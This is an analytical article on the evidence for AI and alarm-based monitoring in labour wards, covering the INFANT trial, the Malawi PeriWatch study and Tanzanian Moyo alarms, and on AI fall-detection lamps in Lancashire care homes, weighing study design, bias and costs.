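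*Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) sets out the plan for another randomised trial, in which several South Korean hospitals will introduce the software in random order. Some of the researchers work for VUNO, a medical AI company in Seoul. To learn whether it matters who receives the score, though, researchers would have to send the same score to nurses on some wards and to emergency teams on others.

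## Monitoring the baby's heartbeat during labour

Maternity units began monitoring babies' heart rates continuously during labour in the 1960s. Contractions can briefly reduce a baby's oxygen supply. Most babies cope well, but one who goes short of oxygen for too long may die or suffer brain damage. The heart rate often changes before that happens, which can give staff time to deliver the baby by caesarean or with instruments.

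A midwife can listen to the baby's heartbeat at intervals, using a trumpet-shaped stethoscope or a hand-held ultrasound device. Cardiotocography (CTG) records the baby's heart rate and the mother's contractions continuously and shows them as a trace on paper or a screen. Staff use the trace to judge the baby's usual heart rate, how much it varies, when it speeds up or slows down, and how those changes are timed in relation to the contractions.

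Midwives and doctors often disagree about the same trace. Pardasani, Vitullo and colleagues (2026), in *Non‐inferiority analysis of a fetal heart rate artificial intelligence algorithm*, note that readings vary between clinicians and when one clinician reads a trace twice. Experience explains part of this, since *Generational Leaps in Intrapartum Fetal Surveillance* describes very wide differences in clinicians' expertise. Doctors also consider the rest of the labour, so a slowing heart rate may worry them more if labour has lasted many hours or the baby has passed its first stool into the waters.

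### Continuous recording compared with listening

Cochrane's *Continuous cardiotocography (CTG) as a form of electronic fetal monitoring (EFM)* (current version 2017) combines 13 trials involving more than 37,000 women. Twelve of the trials compared continuous recording with listening at intervals.

| Outcome | Risk ratio with continuous recording (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Death of the baby during or soon after birth | 0.86 (0.59 to 1.23) |
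| Seizures in the newborn | 0.50 (0.31 to 0.80) |
| Cerebral palsy | 1.75 (0.84 to 3.63) |
| Caesarean section | 1.63 (1.29 to 2.07) |
| Birth with instruments | 1.15 (1.01 to 1.33) |

Continuous recording halved seizures, which affected about one baby in 500. It did not clearly change deaths, which affected about one in 300, but the results are compatible with anything from a reduction of two-fifths to an increase of nearly a quarter. The reviewers don't know whether fewer seizures led to better health later in life. They suggest tracing the babies from these trials, who are now adults.

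Continuous monitoring had drawbacks for the mothers. MDedge's *how does electronic fetal heart rate monitoring affect labor and delivery outcomes* cites an estimate, based on an earlier version of the review, that monitoring 628 women continuously would prevent one seizure and lead to 11 more caesareans. The estimate implies that fewer than 3% of the women in the comparison group had a caesarean, far below current rates in many countries, so the number of extra operations could be quite different today. Continuous recording also makes it harder for women to move around and prevents them from using a birthing pool.

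Most of these results date from before 1994, and one 1985 trial of nearly 13,000 women dominates them. The women had one-to-one care throughout labour, so the trial compared a machine with a midwife who was nearly always there, which is about the most demanding comparison possible. It provides little evidence about wards where one midwife looks after several women and may not manage to listen as often as she should.

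### The INFANT trial

In *Computerised interpretation of fetal heart rate during labour (INFANT)*, Brocklehurst, Field and colleagues (2017) tested whether software that also reads the traces could help staff who misread them. They suspected that much poor care came from failing to recognise abnormal traces. They also thought that some clinicians are bad at recognising patterns, so software could help them more than training would.

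Between January 2010 and August 2013, the researchers randomly assigned 47,062 women at 24 maternity units in the UK and Ireland to two groups. All the women had continuous recording because local staff had judged that they needed it, and all the traces appeared on the same computer system. For half of the women, the software also assessed the overall pattern and raised a blue, yellow or red alert, with red for the most severe abnormalities. It did not advise staff on what to do next.

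In the group with alerts, 172 babies (0.7%) had a poor outcome, compared with 171 (0.7%) in the group without. The adjusted risk ratio was 1.01, with an interval from 0.82 to 1.25, so alerts are unlikely to reduce poor outcomes by more than about a fifth. Caesarean rates were also close, at 24.4% with alerts and 23.8% without. Parents' questionnaires about 6,707 of the children at age two showed no significant difference in development.

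A "poor outcome" included death, brain injury that needed cooling treatment, and a stay of at least two days in the neonatal unit with signs that the baby had been in difficulty at birth. Those stays made up 291 of the 343 poor outcomes. Only 13 babies died, seven with alerts and six without, which is too few to measure an effect on deaths alone, even in a trial of this size.

At least one alert went off in 97.5% of labours, and a red alert went off in about 11%. Philip Steer, one of the researchers, checked the last red alert on 473 readable traces and judged that 58% reflected a valid concern about the baby. In another 27%, the monitor had picked up the mother's heart rate instead of the baby's.

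A valid concern also did not usually mean a bad outcome. After the trial, the researchers ran the software on the other group's recordings and found that it would have raised red alerts for 2,413 women. Even if every poor outcome in that group had followed a red alert, only about 7% of those women would have had a baby with a poor outcome. Staff therefore had good reason not to treat every red alert as an emergency.

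### Why the alerts didn't help

The software gave a red alert when it detected a severe abnormality. In the later analysis of the recordings, the median time from the last red alert to birth was 58 minutes in both groups, so staff who saw the alerts delivered babies no sooner than staff who didn't.

A panel of an obstetrician, a neonatologist and a midwife reviewed the worst cases. Among babies with a poor outcome and a build-up of acid in the blood, a sign of oxygen shortage, the panel judged that better care might have helped 14 of 35 in the group with alerts and 13 of 36 in the group without. Most of the failures in care seemed to happen after staff had recognised that the trace was abnormal. Brocklehurst and colleagues concluded that recognition was not the main problem. Their software left the response to clinicians, and the trial gave staff no extra training in how to respond.

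This explanation fits the unchanged time to birth and is probably a large part of the answer. But it rests on only 71 babies, and reviewers who know that a baby was harmed can easily find a decision that looks wrong. The false red alerts may also have mattered. The same staff looked after both groups, so they may have learned from the alerts and become better at reading traces without them. The researchers acknowledge this possibility, although such learning would not help the clinicians they thought training couldn't improve.

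In more than 60% of the cases, the panel did not think different care would have prevented the harm, which also suggests a limit on what any alert could achieve.

Staff did change their behaviour a little. They took blood samples from the baby's scalp to check for oxygen shortage in 10.3% of labours where they could see the alerts and 9.5% of those where they could not. Yellow alerts were also 13% less frequent when staff could see them. Staff may have responded to early alerts by reducing the drugs that strengthen contractions, but the researchers had no direct evidence of this.

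The researchers had also worried that midwives would leave women alone more often because the software was monitoring the baby. As a rough measure of presence, they counted how often staff signed in to the bedside computer with a thumbprint. Staff signed in 4.2 times an hour in both groups, so there was no sign of automation complacency.

The results for another system, Omniview-SisPorto, differ by type of study. *Generational Leaps in Intrapartum Fetal Surveillance* describes a Portuguese hospital where caesareans and brain injuries from lack of oxygen both fell over 14 years of using it, though many other things about the maternity unit could also have improved in that time. *A randomised clinical trial of intrapartum fetal monitoring with computer analysis* sets out a plan to test whether the system's real-time alerts would reduce acid build-up in babies' blood. According to Brocklehurst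 and colleagues, the trial recruited 7,730 women and found no evidence that they did.

### Newer AI systems

The software in INFANT is now old, and machine learning might read traces better, but any improvement so far has been small. *Artificial Intelligence in Obstetrics*, a review from August 2026, reports that AI systems typically score between 0.60 and 0.70 on the C-statistic, where 0.5 is no better than chance. One system that learned from traces paired with blood tests at birth scored about 0.68, similar to expert clinicians. The review attributes these results partly to small datasets and noisy signals, and says that AI is not routinely used to read traces.

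Experts may score no higher because the trace contains only limited information about the baby's oxygen. A better algorithm can't recover information the sensors never recorded. The US health research agency ARPA-H is funding a search for better signals. According to Health Data Management's *ARPA-H plans to start combining new fetal monitoring signals in June 2027* (2026), ARPA-H's childbirth programme will then work out how to present those signals as one result clinicians can use.

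Researchers have also tested AI as a second opinion. In *Randomised study of human machine collaboration for cardiotocography interpretation during labour* (2026), clinicians with AI support agreed more with one another and were better at detecting babies with acidic blood. When the clinician and the AI disagreed, the AI was right 67.5% of the time. But specificity stayed at around 60% in both groups, meaning that clinicians still suspected a problem in about four of every ten babies who didn't have one.

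These readings did not affect anyone's care, so the study could not show whether babies benefit. Pardasani and colleagues, several of whom work for GE HealthCare, likewise compared the company's algorithm with nurses' readings of stored traces from five US hospitals. An algorithm that matches nurses could make readings more consistent, but INFANT suggests that consistent readings aren't enough to improve outcomes for babies. No randomised trial of the newer AI systems seems to have reported outcomes for babies by early December 2026.

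### A maternity hospital in Malawi

The most striking result for AI comes from a hospital in Malawi with more than 7,000 births a year. *Can artificial intelligence-augmented fetal monitoring prevent intrapartum stillbirth and neonatal death* (Chiweza, Iwuh and colleagues, 2022) describes introducing a system called PeriWatch Vigilance there. The software provisionally interprets the trace and alerts staff, who pass concerns on to a senior doctor.

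In the six months before, 44 of 3,843 births (1.14%) ended in a stillbirth during labour or an early newborn death. In the six months after, eight of 4,083 did (0.20%), a rate 83% lower. Stillbirths during labour fell from 15 to one and early newborn deaths from 29 to seven.

A change this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The hospital also had far more deaths to prevent than the units in INFANT, where 13 of 46,614 babies died. Ajayi and Nwankwo (2026) explain in *AI in the Labour Ward* that Malawi has too few trained health workers. Listening properly takes a midwife's time, including one-to-one care in the last stage of labour. Chiweza and colleagues say that hospitals in poor countries mostly can't provide this, but they don't report how many midwives this hospital had.

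But the monitors were in only four of the nine labour rooms, along with two rooms for women not yet in labour. At the old death rate, there would have been about 47 deaths in the second period, but there were only eight in the whole hospital. If women had been spread evenly across the labour rooms, and the monitors had prevented every death in the four rooms that had them, there would still have been about 26 deaths in the other five.

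Staff used a risk assessment to decide who got a monitor, so the women in most danger may have been in those four rooms. That would explain some of the gap. It would explain all of it only if staff had put at least 83% of the babies who would otherwise have died on monitors, and then saved every one. Chiweza and colleagues note that low-risk women are hard to identify in countries where care during pregnancy is poor, so something else probably improved too.

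There are several possible explanations. The researchers trained staff to recognise abnormal heart rates, which could have helped women in every room. Obstetricians were available day and night to interpret the alerts, which is unusual in Malawi, though it's unclear from the letter whether this was new. The project took place at the height of the Covid-19 pandemic, which could have made the first six months unusually bad. Staff also knew they were part of a project to save babies and may have tried harder.

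The way staff recorded deaths may also have changed. A monitor attached on arrival can show that a baby has already died, and that death would then no longer count as a stillbirth during labour. The researchers don't report stillbirths before labour, so readers can't check whether this happened. A change in recording would not explain the fall in newborn deaths, which made up more than half of the improvement.

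PeriGen, which makes the software, provided it free along with technical support. Texas Children's Hospital and the United Nations Population Fund funded the research, and the researchers declared no conflicts of interest. A hospital that buys the system may not get the same help from PeriGen, though that help doesn't make the counts wrong. PeriGen's website also features *How AI monitoring is cutting stillbirths and neonatal deaths* (Kimeu, 2024), a Guardian article about an 18-year-old who had a healthy son by caesarean after the software detected possible difficulties. Nobody can know whether a midwife would have detected them too, or whether the baby would have been fine anyway.

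Caesareans rose from 10.49% of births to 12.59%, about 86 more than expected at the old rate, and about 39 fewer babies died than expected. If the extra operations caused the whole improvement, nearly one in two saved a baby, which seems implausible. Some of the benefit could have come from performing other caesareans sooner. The hospital was unusually well prepared to do this, since 95% of its caesareans took place within 30 minutes of the decision. It also had few infected wounds and, in 2021, no deaths of mothers from direct complications of pregnancy or birth. Where surgery is less safe, the same rise in caesareans could lead to mothers' deaths.

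### Alarms without AI in Tanzania and Nepal

Researchers in Tanzania have tested continuous monitoring in randomised studies using Moyo, a battery-powered monitor that doesn't use AI. It straps onto the mother and sounds an alarm when the baby's heart rate stays outside fixed limits.

Kamala, Kidanto and colleagues (2019) studied 2,973 low-risk women at the national hospital in Dar es Salaam in *Effectiveness of a Novel Continuous Doppler (Moyo) Versus Intermittent Doppler*. Five midwives and two nursing assistants covered 20 delivery beds on each shift, so the hospital was a reasonable place to test whether a machine helps when midwives are scarce. Half of the women wore the Moyo monitor throughout labour. For the others, midwives were supposed to listen with a hand-held device every half hour, and more often near the end.

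Staff found an abnormal heart rate in 13.3% of women with Moyo and 9.8% of those without, but there were 11 deaths with Moyo and 10 without. With so few deaths, the trial could not have detected even a large benefit. Caesareans were more common with Moyo (18.9% against 12.9%), but adjusting for differences between the groups at the start made the gap much smaller.

The slow response probably limited any benefit. After staff detected an abnormal heart rate, the median time to birth was 73 minutes with Moyo and 40 minutes without. Part of that gap could be because an earlier alarm lengthens the measured time, even if the baby is born at the same moment. But women with abnormal heart rates who needed a caesarean waited nearly two hours in both groups. The operating theatres were in another building, and more urgent cases sometimes went first.

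In the comparison group, staff using a hand-held device found abnormal heart rates in 9.8% of low-risk births, up from 4.5% in the hospital's earlier records, when staff used the same kind of device. That increase is larger than the one associated with Moyo. All the staff had received training, and research nurses were on the ward collecting data, so midwives may have listened more carefully or recorded more of what they heard. The increase supports the suspicion that training contributed to the improvement in Malawi.

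A much bigger study, *Outcomes of a Program to Reduce Birth-Related Mortality in Tanzania* (Kamala, Ersdal and Moshiro, 2025), evaluated the Safer Births programme at 30 health facilities, which started it in stages. The final analysis included 277,734 babies. The programme combined regular practice in simulated emergencies, local data, trained facilitators and new equipment. The equipment included Moyo, according to the ISRCTN Registry's *SaferBirths Bundle*.

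Deaths around birth fell from 15.3 to 12.5 per 1,000, an adjusted reduction of 18%. All of the improvement was in newborn deaths in the first 24 hours, which fell from 6.4 to 3.9 per 1,000. Stillbirths during labour hardly changed, at 8.6 and 8.7. If the heart monitor had been responsible, stillbirths during labour should have fallen, because those are the deaths an alarm could help staff prevent. Better care of babies after birth more likely explains the improvement. However, the results don't show how consistently midwives used the monitors, so low use could be why stillbirths didn't fall.

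Results from Nepal on the response to abnormal heart rates are more encouraging. In *Evaluating the implementation of intermittent versus continuous fetal heart rate monitoring*, Basnet, Gurung and colleagues (2026) compared two periods at seven hospitals. Midwives first used Moyo for checks at intervals and later left it on throughout labour. The median time from the first abnormal heart rate to birth fell from 132 to 73 minutes, and the share of babies who did not cry at birth fell from 11.5% to 10.0%.

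Stillbirths during labour fell from 4.5 to 3.0 per 1,000, but the adjusted interval ranges from a 75% reduction to a 70% increase. The study did not randomise the women, and the first period included only 61 whose babies had an abnormal heart rate. More than half of all eligible women never had a Moyo monitor. The study suggests that alarms can speed up care in some hospitals, but it is weak evidence about deaths.

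### Does a machine help most where midwives are scarcest?

The contrast between Britain and Malawi suggests that machine monitoring helps most where staff have the least time to watch. A monitor can add little if a midwife is already in the room, but it may detect many problems that an overstretched midwife would miss. This hypothesis is sensible, but it doesn't account for what happens after the monitor raises an alert.

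In this invented example, three wards each have 100 babies in danger, and a monitor raises the number staff know about to 95. On the first ward, staff notice 90 without the monitor and can save 80% of the babies they know about, so the monitor saves four more. On the second, staff notice only 40 without it but can save the same share, so it saves 44 more. On the third, staff also notice 40 without it, but they can save only 20% because the operating theatre is usually busy, so the monitor saves 11 more.

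British units probably resemble the first ward, although INFANT suggests that their staff did not always act on what they noticed. The hospital in Malawi may have resembled the second, with too few people to listen but obstetricians on hand and a fast route to surgery. That combination is rare, because places that lack midwives usually lack surgeons and theatres too. Such places are more like the third ward, and the long waits in Dar es Salaam fit this pattern.

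The evidence for the hypothesis is therefore weak. It comes mainly from one before-and-after study with an implausibly large effect, while the large Tanzanian study found no fall in the deaths that a heart monitor should prevent. Broader improvements in care have a better record. *Fler barn överlever med bättre förlossningsvård i Afrika* (Delaryd, 2026) reports that stillbirths and newborn deaths fell by 22% when four African countries improved care during childbirth. Even a quarter of the effect reported in Malawi would roughly match that reduction, so AI monitoring deserves a proper test.

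Little research of this kind exists. *Digital Health Interventions in Emergency Obstetric and Newborn Care Services*, a review of digital tools in poorer countries, found three studies of decision support for health workers, one of which involved AI and fetal monitoring. Chiweza and colleagues call for a trial comparing their system with ordinary continuous recording, listening, or both. They say the trial should take place only where surgery is safe.

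Such a trial would be feasible. If the starting death rate matched Malawi's before the monitors arrived, about 4,000 births in each group would be enough to detect a halving of deaths, though detecting a 20% reduction would take about 30,000. One group should have a simple alarm such as Moyo, with the same training and access to obstetricians as the AI group. Without that comparison, a hospital could pay for AI when a fixed-threshold alarm and a doctor on call would have saved as many babies.

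## AI fall detection in care homes

In care homes, as on understaffed maternity wards, a few staff watch over many people, and residents often fall alone in their bedrooms at night. In July 2023 the NHS board for Lancashire and South Cumbria, in north-west England, tried cheap radar sensors to detect these falls. The sensors raised alerts when nobody had fallen, and homes reported significant alarm fatigue. Capstick, Akhtar and colleagues write in *Evaluation of Nobi Pilot, Lancashire and South Cumbria* (2026) that the sensors created work for staff without a proportionate benefit.

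The board then paid £40,000 for AI ceiling lamps from Nobi, with eight lamps in each of two homes. After four months, one of the homes reported 84% fewer falls, according to ITV News' *New AI lamps helping reduce residents' falls in care homes in Cumbria* (2024). The board later funded about 800 lamps in around 80 homes.

Capstick and colleagues evaluated this larger scheme and estimated that the lamps reduced falls by about a third. Researchers at Lancaster University analysed the data and wrote the report with the board's own programme team, which had collected much of the information. Nobi supplied the records of falls.

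### How the lamps work

The lamp lights the bedroom like any other, but it also contains optical sensors and a processor that runs computer vision software, which interprets images, usually using machine learning. According to Lancaster University's *Lancashire and South Cumbria Care home falls cut by a third*, when the software detects a fall, the lamp plays a message asking if the resident is okay. If the resident calls for help or doesn't answer, staff receive an alert with an image of where and how the fall happened. Residents can choose whether staff see full images, stick figures or no images at all.

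The lamp also has functions that are supposed to prevent falls. It turns on a soft light when a resident gets out of bed at night, and staff can set it to alert them when a high-risk resident sits on the edge of the bed or gets up.

After a fall, staff can replay what led to it. THIIS's *Care home in Essex introduces AI-powered smart lighting for residents with dementia* describes footage covering the 15 seconds before and after an incident. One Lancashire manager wanted longer recordings because some residents were back in their armchairs before anyone arrived, and staff could not see how they had got there.

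### A third fewer falls

Each lamp spent its first few weeks in "learning mode". It recorded falls while the software adjusted to the room, but it sent staff no alerts and its prevention functions were off. The researchers used this period as the baseline and compared it with "active mode", when the alerts and prevention functions were on.

The data covered 840 residents, of whom 628 experienced both modes. Those 628 spent an average of 36 days in learning mode and 196 in active mode. About half were 85 or older.

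In learning mode, residents averaged 1.85 falls a month. The report's headline figure for active mode, 1.28, comes from a statistical model. The lamps recorded a lower average of 1.03 for all residents and 1.06 for those who experienced both modes. The researchers adjusted for other possible causes of the drop, which made their estimate of the benefit smaller.

| Reduction in falls in active mode | All 840 residents | The 628 who experienced both modes |
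|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 49.5% | 47.7% |
| Adjusted for date | 39.2% | 38.5% |
| Adjusted for date and resident | 31.4% | 32.3% |

Homes switched to active mode at different times, so on any given day some lamps were active and others were still learning. The researchers could therefore account for days when falls were more common everywhere, such as during staff holidays. Adjusting for the resident means comparing each person with themselves, so the result doesn't depend on healthier people moving into the rooms.

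The analysis of the 628 was a sensitivity analysis, which checks whether a result holds under a reasonable change in method, and the result did hold. The researchers also worried that the lamps might record one fall several times, so they counted days with at least one fall rather than individual falls. The odds of such a day were 33% lower in active mode.

Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but learning mode always came before active mode, and other things may have changed in between. For example, staff had training on falls while the lamps were in learning mode. Capstick and colleagues suggest that residents grew frailer during the study, which would increase falls and hide some of the benefit. But they also found that residents aged 95 and over fell much less than younger ones, perhaps because they moved about less. Someone who can no longer walk has fewer chances to fall, so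 growing frailty could also have made the lamps look more effective than they were.

### Regression to the mean

The board offered lamps to homes with high rates of emergency calls for falls, and managers put them in the rooms of the residents they thought most likely to fall. This was a sensible way to help people, but it complicates the evaluation because unusually high or low results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, an effect called regression to the mean.

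If 100 residents each fall once a month on average, about eight of them will fall three or more times in any one month by chance alone, averaging 3.3 falls each. If the home gives lamps to those eight, they will probably average one fall each the following month, a 70% reduction, even if the lamps have no effect.

The pilot was especially prone to regression to the mean because it had only eight lamps per home and the board had picked the two homes with the most falls and ambulance activity. This could explain part of the difference between the pilot's 84% reduction and the 32% reduction in the larger scheme.

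A run of bad luck is less likely to distort the baseline in the larger scheme, because learning mode began after the board had chosen the homes. Before installation, each home also needed a Wi-Fi survey and sometimes months of upgrades. Any unlucky run would mostly have ended by then, so the learning-mode count should be a fairer baseline than the calls that got the home into the scheme.

The problem remains for individual residents, because managers chose their rooms much closer to installation. If a manager chose someone who was falling because of an infection or a new drug, the extra falls could have continued through a 36-day learning period and stopped later. Comparing residents with themselves doesn't correct for this, since the change happens within the same person. A comparison group of equally high-risk residents without lamps would have helped, and Capstick and colleagues acknowledge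 that their falls analysis lacked one.

### The lamps counted their own successes

1.85 falls a month is about 22 a year. *Reduction of Time on the Ground Related to Real-Time Video Detection* (Bayen, 2021) cites an average of 4.1 a year for nursing home residents with dementia. The Lancashire residents were at unusually high risk, and staff don't learn of every fall, so some of the gap is real. But the lamps probably also counted events that a nurse wouldn't call a fall.

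Bayen studied a similar system made by SafelyYou, an American company whose AI cameras detect falls in homes for people with dementia. Reviewers who watched the videos classified 93 of 272 recorded falls as slow, intentional descents with a safe landing. The manager of Kendal Care Home in Lancashire described a man with Parkinson's disease who often knelt to look under his bed, and the lamp reported this as a fall.

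Cleaners also set off false alerts, which staff could prevent by pressing a button that paused the lamp. Staff had more reason to press it once alerts were reaching their phones. If they pressed it more often in active mode, recorded falls would have dropped even if residents fell just as often. But weak Wi-Fi in learning mode may have caused the lamps to miss falls, which would make the baseline too low and the benefit look smaller. Checking a random sample of footage from both periods would show how much these errors mattered.

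Kendal allows a partial check because its staff kept their own records of falls. The researchers compared 21 residents whose rooms got lamps in October 2025 with 80 whose rooms did not. Across both groups, staff recorded 117 falls in the three months before installation and 151 in the three months after. Falls rose by about 0.25 per resident per month in rooms without lamps and hardly changed in rooms with them. The difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.034).

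This result favours the lamps, but residents who got them had been falling about twice as often as the others. The baseline was also the period just before installation, when the manager was probably deciding who needed a lamp. Regression to the mean could therefore produce the same pattern.

Better detection can also hide a benefit by increasing the number of falls that staff record. When seven care homes in Suffolk installed the same lamps, recorded falls rose, which the evaluator attributed to the lamps detecting falls nobody had witnessed. Fracture counts would be less affected, because staff are much less likely to overlook a broken hip, but Capstick and colleagues did not measure injuries.

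### Ambulance call-outs

The researchers used ambulance records from April 2024 to early 2026, which don't depend on what the lamps detect, to compare 57 homes with lamps and 371 without. They measured how call-outs changed after each home's lamps went live and subtracted the change in homes without lamps over the same period.

Homes with lamps had 1.48 fewer call-outs a month than expected, a 23% reduction from an average of 6.58. This narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053), with a 95% interval, calculated from the p-value, from a 45% reduction to no change. Call-outs that ended with a trip to hospital fell by 0.84 a month, or 24%, which was significant (p = 0.040). One passage in the report's summary mistakenly gives 1.48 as the reduction in hospital trips.

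The comparison homes help rule out regional changes, such as a mild winter or a new ambulance policy, but not regression to the mean. Most of them were not in the scheme because they had fewer calls for falls, so their numbers were not unusually high to begin with.

Capstick and colleagues noticed that the lamps seemed to have some effect just before they went live, and suggest that preparing for them had already changed how staff worked. But call-outs would also have dropped early if the homes were simply returning to normal. Kendal had only one call-out of any kind in the three months before its lamps arrived. It has 120 rooms, so if it qualified under the usual rule, it had made more than 26 emergency calls for falls in an earlier six-month period. (Local officials could also add homes to the list for other reasons.)

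The 23% drop in call-outs is also hard to explain, because only about a fifth of rooms had lamps and the figures included call-outs for every cause, from strokes to chest infections. The researchers consider a drop of that size plausible because falls decreased by a similar amount.

If falls cause half of a home's call-outs, and residents with lamps account for half of those, then a quarter of all call-outs follow falls by residents with lamps. Preventing a third of those falls would reduce the home's total call-outs by about 8%. To reduce the total by 23%, the lamps would have to eliminate more than 90% of the call-outs for those falls.

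The true effect could well be nearer 8%, which is comfortably within the interval. It could also be somewhat larger if staff can tell from replays that a resident doesn't need an ambulance. Many residents take blood thinners, which make a head injury more dangerous, and one home used to call an ambulance whenever such a resident had a fall that nobody saw. Staff there can now check the replay to see whether the resident hit their head.

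Xiong, Bayen and colleagues (2019), in *Real-Time Video Detection of Falls in Dementia Care Facility*, tested this use of video in six American homes. Of 193 residents, 55 had SafelyYou cameras, which let staff watch each fall immediately afterwards. They reported 75% fewer visits by emergency crews and 80% fewer trips to the emergency department.

Those percentages compare raw totals (13 crew visits against 52, and seven hospital trips against 36), even though far more residents had no camera. If the comparison group was the other 138 residents, crew visits per resident were about 37% lower and hospital trips about 51% lower. That would still be a large benefit, but the researchers did not assign the cameras at random, and all nine authors held stock or stock options in SafelyYou.

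The financial case for the Lancashire lamps depends on how much they reduce ambulance call-outs. Each lamp costs £751 a year for the first three years. After subtracting this cost, Capstick and colleagues estimate that the NHS would save £8,601 to £26,096 per home per year in the scenarios they consider most realistic. The university's announcement gives the savings before subtracting the cost of the lamps, £16,110 to £33,606. If the lamps reduced call-outs by only 8%, the lower estimate would become a loss.

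### What staff did with the lamps

Capstick and colleagues surveyed 59 managers and 169 other staff. Of the managers, 89.4% had not reduced one-to-one care, in which a carer stays with a single resident. Most managers also reported no change in how staff monitored residents at night, and most staff said they made as many in-person checks as before.

Carers still go round at night, so the lamps freed up less time than their makers might hope, but the rounds also protect residents from automation complacency. Some staff reported that the lamps had missed falls, which the researchers attribute to unreliable Wi-Fi, and a carer on a night round can find a resident the lamp has missed. Carers can also check whether residents are warm, comfortable and dry, which Kendal's manager pointed out a lamp can't detect.

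Most staff liked the system, and 84.3% found it easy to respond to its fall alerts, but 22.6% said they had received no training. Trained staff were much more likely to feel confident about managing the risk of falls, though this doesn't show that they prevented more falls.

The lamps only cover the rooms where they are installed, so they can miss falls by residents who wander. One home withdrew one-to-one care from a resident with a lamp, and the resident walked out of the bedroom and fell. A separate project reduced one-to-one care overnight for six residents, saving £467,296 a year in total. That is nearly £78,000 per resident, about 100 times the annual price of a lamp, so commissioners have a strong incentive to make similar reductions. The report doesn't record how often those six residents fell afterwards.

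### Faster help after a fall

Staff took an average of 11 minutes to reach a fallen resident when the system was in learning mode and 2.99 minutes when it was in active mode. This faster response is stronger evidence than the reduction in falls, because an alert obviously and immediately affects how soon staff learn that someone needs help. Regression to the mean is also a less likely explanation, since managers chose residents for their risk of falling, not for how long they had waited for help.

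Some of the improvement may have come from the board's supervision rather than the alerts. At monthly meetings, the board identified homes where staff took more than ten minutes to respond, and then offered those homes support. Staff may respond more slowly in a home that buys the lamps without this supervision.

Eight minutes less on the floor spares a resident pain and fear, but the greatest medical danger comes from much longer waits. A "long lie", usually defined as more than an hour on the floor after a fall, can cause dehydration, hypothermia, pressure injuries and potentially fatal muscle breakdown. Capstick and colleagues cite a review that found about 20% of older people who fall have a long lie. These people tend to have worse outcomes, partly because those who can't get up are often frailer to begin with.

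The Lancashire averages don't show how many long lies the lamps prevented. A few very long waits can skew an average. Even in active mode, one resident waited 362 minutes, slightly longer than the longest wait in learning mode. The report would have been more useful with medians and a count of waits over an hour.

Bayen's study of SafelyYou, a camera-based fall detection system, followed 66 residents with dementia in six Californian care homes for ten months. For the first two months, the cameras recorded falls but staff did not regularly see the videos. For the next four, staff reviewed the videos every week. For the last four, they also received a phone call as soon as the system detected a fall.

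| | Recording only | Weekly review | Immediate alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait for staff | 35.3 minutes | 15.9 minutes | 7.0 minutes |
| Median wait for staff | 7.6 minutes | 2.4 minutes | 2.8 minutes |
| Average time on the floor | 43.2 minutes | 22.9 minutes | 13.6 minutes |
| Median time on the floor | 23.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes | 9.3 minutes |

Eight of the 26 falls with complete data in the first period left a resident on the floor for more than an hour, compared with none of the 141 in the last period. Residents got up without help after only six of 253 falls, so they almost always needed someone to come and help.

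The median wait had already dropped to 2.4 minutes before the immediate alerts began. Staff may have learned from the videos when and where to check, or they may have come sooner because they knew the cameras recorded how long they took. The alerts seem to have made little difference to the wait after a typical fall, but the average wait more than halved once they began, which suggests they prevented many of the longest waits. Alerts should help most in these cases, because nobody would otherwise have known about the fall.

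Residents also stayed on the floor for about seven minutes after the first carer arrived, often because lifting them took two people. A faster alert can't shorten that part of the wait if the second carer is busy.

The study was small, had no comparison group, and included SafelyYou employees among its authors. But a drop from eight in 26 to none in 141 is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the Lancashire results are in the same direction. Fall detection probably does prevent long lies in homes where someone is free to respond.

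### Preventing the next fall

NHS Lancashire and South Cumbria ICB says in its own announcement, *AI ceiling light reduces falls* (2026), that the lamps reduce and prevent falls. Faster help might stop a resident from trying to get up alone and falling again, but a one-third drop in falls would have to come mainly from the night light, the early alerts or what staff learn from replays.

Early alerts seem the least promising, because staff who take three minutes to reach a fallen resident will rarely arrive in time to prevent a fall. The same is true of hospital bed alarms. The light avoids this problem because it works without a carer.

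Replays can show staff causes they would otherwise have to guess. At Kendal, staff saw in the footage that a man kept taking his suitcase out of the wardrobe, putting it down behind him and tripping over it, so they asked his family to take it home. At another home, a woman had unexplained bruises, and the lamp showed she was regularly falling at night and getting herself back to bed. Staff switched on the night light and added a grab rail, and she fell much less often. At a third home, replays showed that a resident's falls followed seizures, and a doctor changed her medication.

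These stories show how replays could prevent falls, but they can't show how often this happens, because homes sent them in as examples of the lamps' benefits. *Reduction in Fall Rate in Dementia Managed Care Through Video Incident Review*, an early SafelyYou pilot from 2016, tested the idea in a Californian home with 40 bedrooms. Capstick and colleagues report that falls there dropped from 12 at the start to two in the last month.

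Staff in the pilot moved furniture that residents had tripped over and began checking high-risk residents every hour at night instead of every two hours. The extra checks took staff time and could account for much of the improvement. Regression to the mean is also a serious concern because SafelyYou says it provided the system for ten residents who had fallen repeatedly.

The Lancashire data could help separate these explanations. If the night light prevents falls, the rate should drop as soon as the lamps become active. If staff are learning from replays, it should fall gradually over the following months as they deal with one hazard after another. A graph of falls by week since activation would show which pattern occurred, but the report only compares the two periods as a whole.

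### Earlier devices and the missing trials

Capstick and colleagues also reviewed 29 earlier studies and reports on fall detection, covering wearable devices, cameras, sensors and alarms. Most found no significant reduction in falls. Only two of the individual studies found a significant reduction compared with a control group, and one of those was the small Italian hospital study, whose estimated reduction was too large to accept as it stood. Results for long lies, ambulance calls and hospital visits were much more favourable, but many of these studies had no control group.

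That pattern suggests that fall detection mainly helps people after they have fallen. The Lancashire lamps may be better than earlier devices, because few of those combined a night light with replays. But the evidence that the lamps prevent falls comes from a before-and-after comparison, a design that has produced many of the field's most optimistic results.

The evaluation of the lamps in Suffolk shows how such results can mislead. THIIS's *NHS evaluation links AI-enabled lighting with fewer falls-related hospital admissions* reports "up to" 75% fewer hospital visits for falls and "up to" 65% fewer ambulance call-outs, comparing the six months before installation with the six months after. The evaluation covered only 87 rooms in seven homes, so chance could easily explain much of these best figures.

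SafelyYou planned a randomised trial that could have provided better evidence. The trial's registration, *Fall Detection and Prevention for Memory Care Through Real-time Artificial Intelligence*, describes 460 participants, with AI cameras for one group and none for the other. A person would review each event the cameras detected and alert the home's staff. According to the registration, earlier pilots reduced falls across whole facilities by 38% in one case and 80% in another. The trial would have tested those claims.

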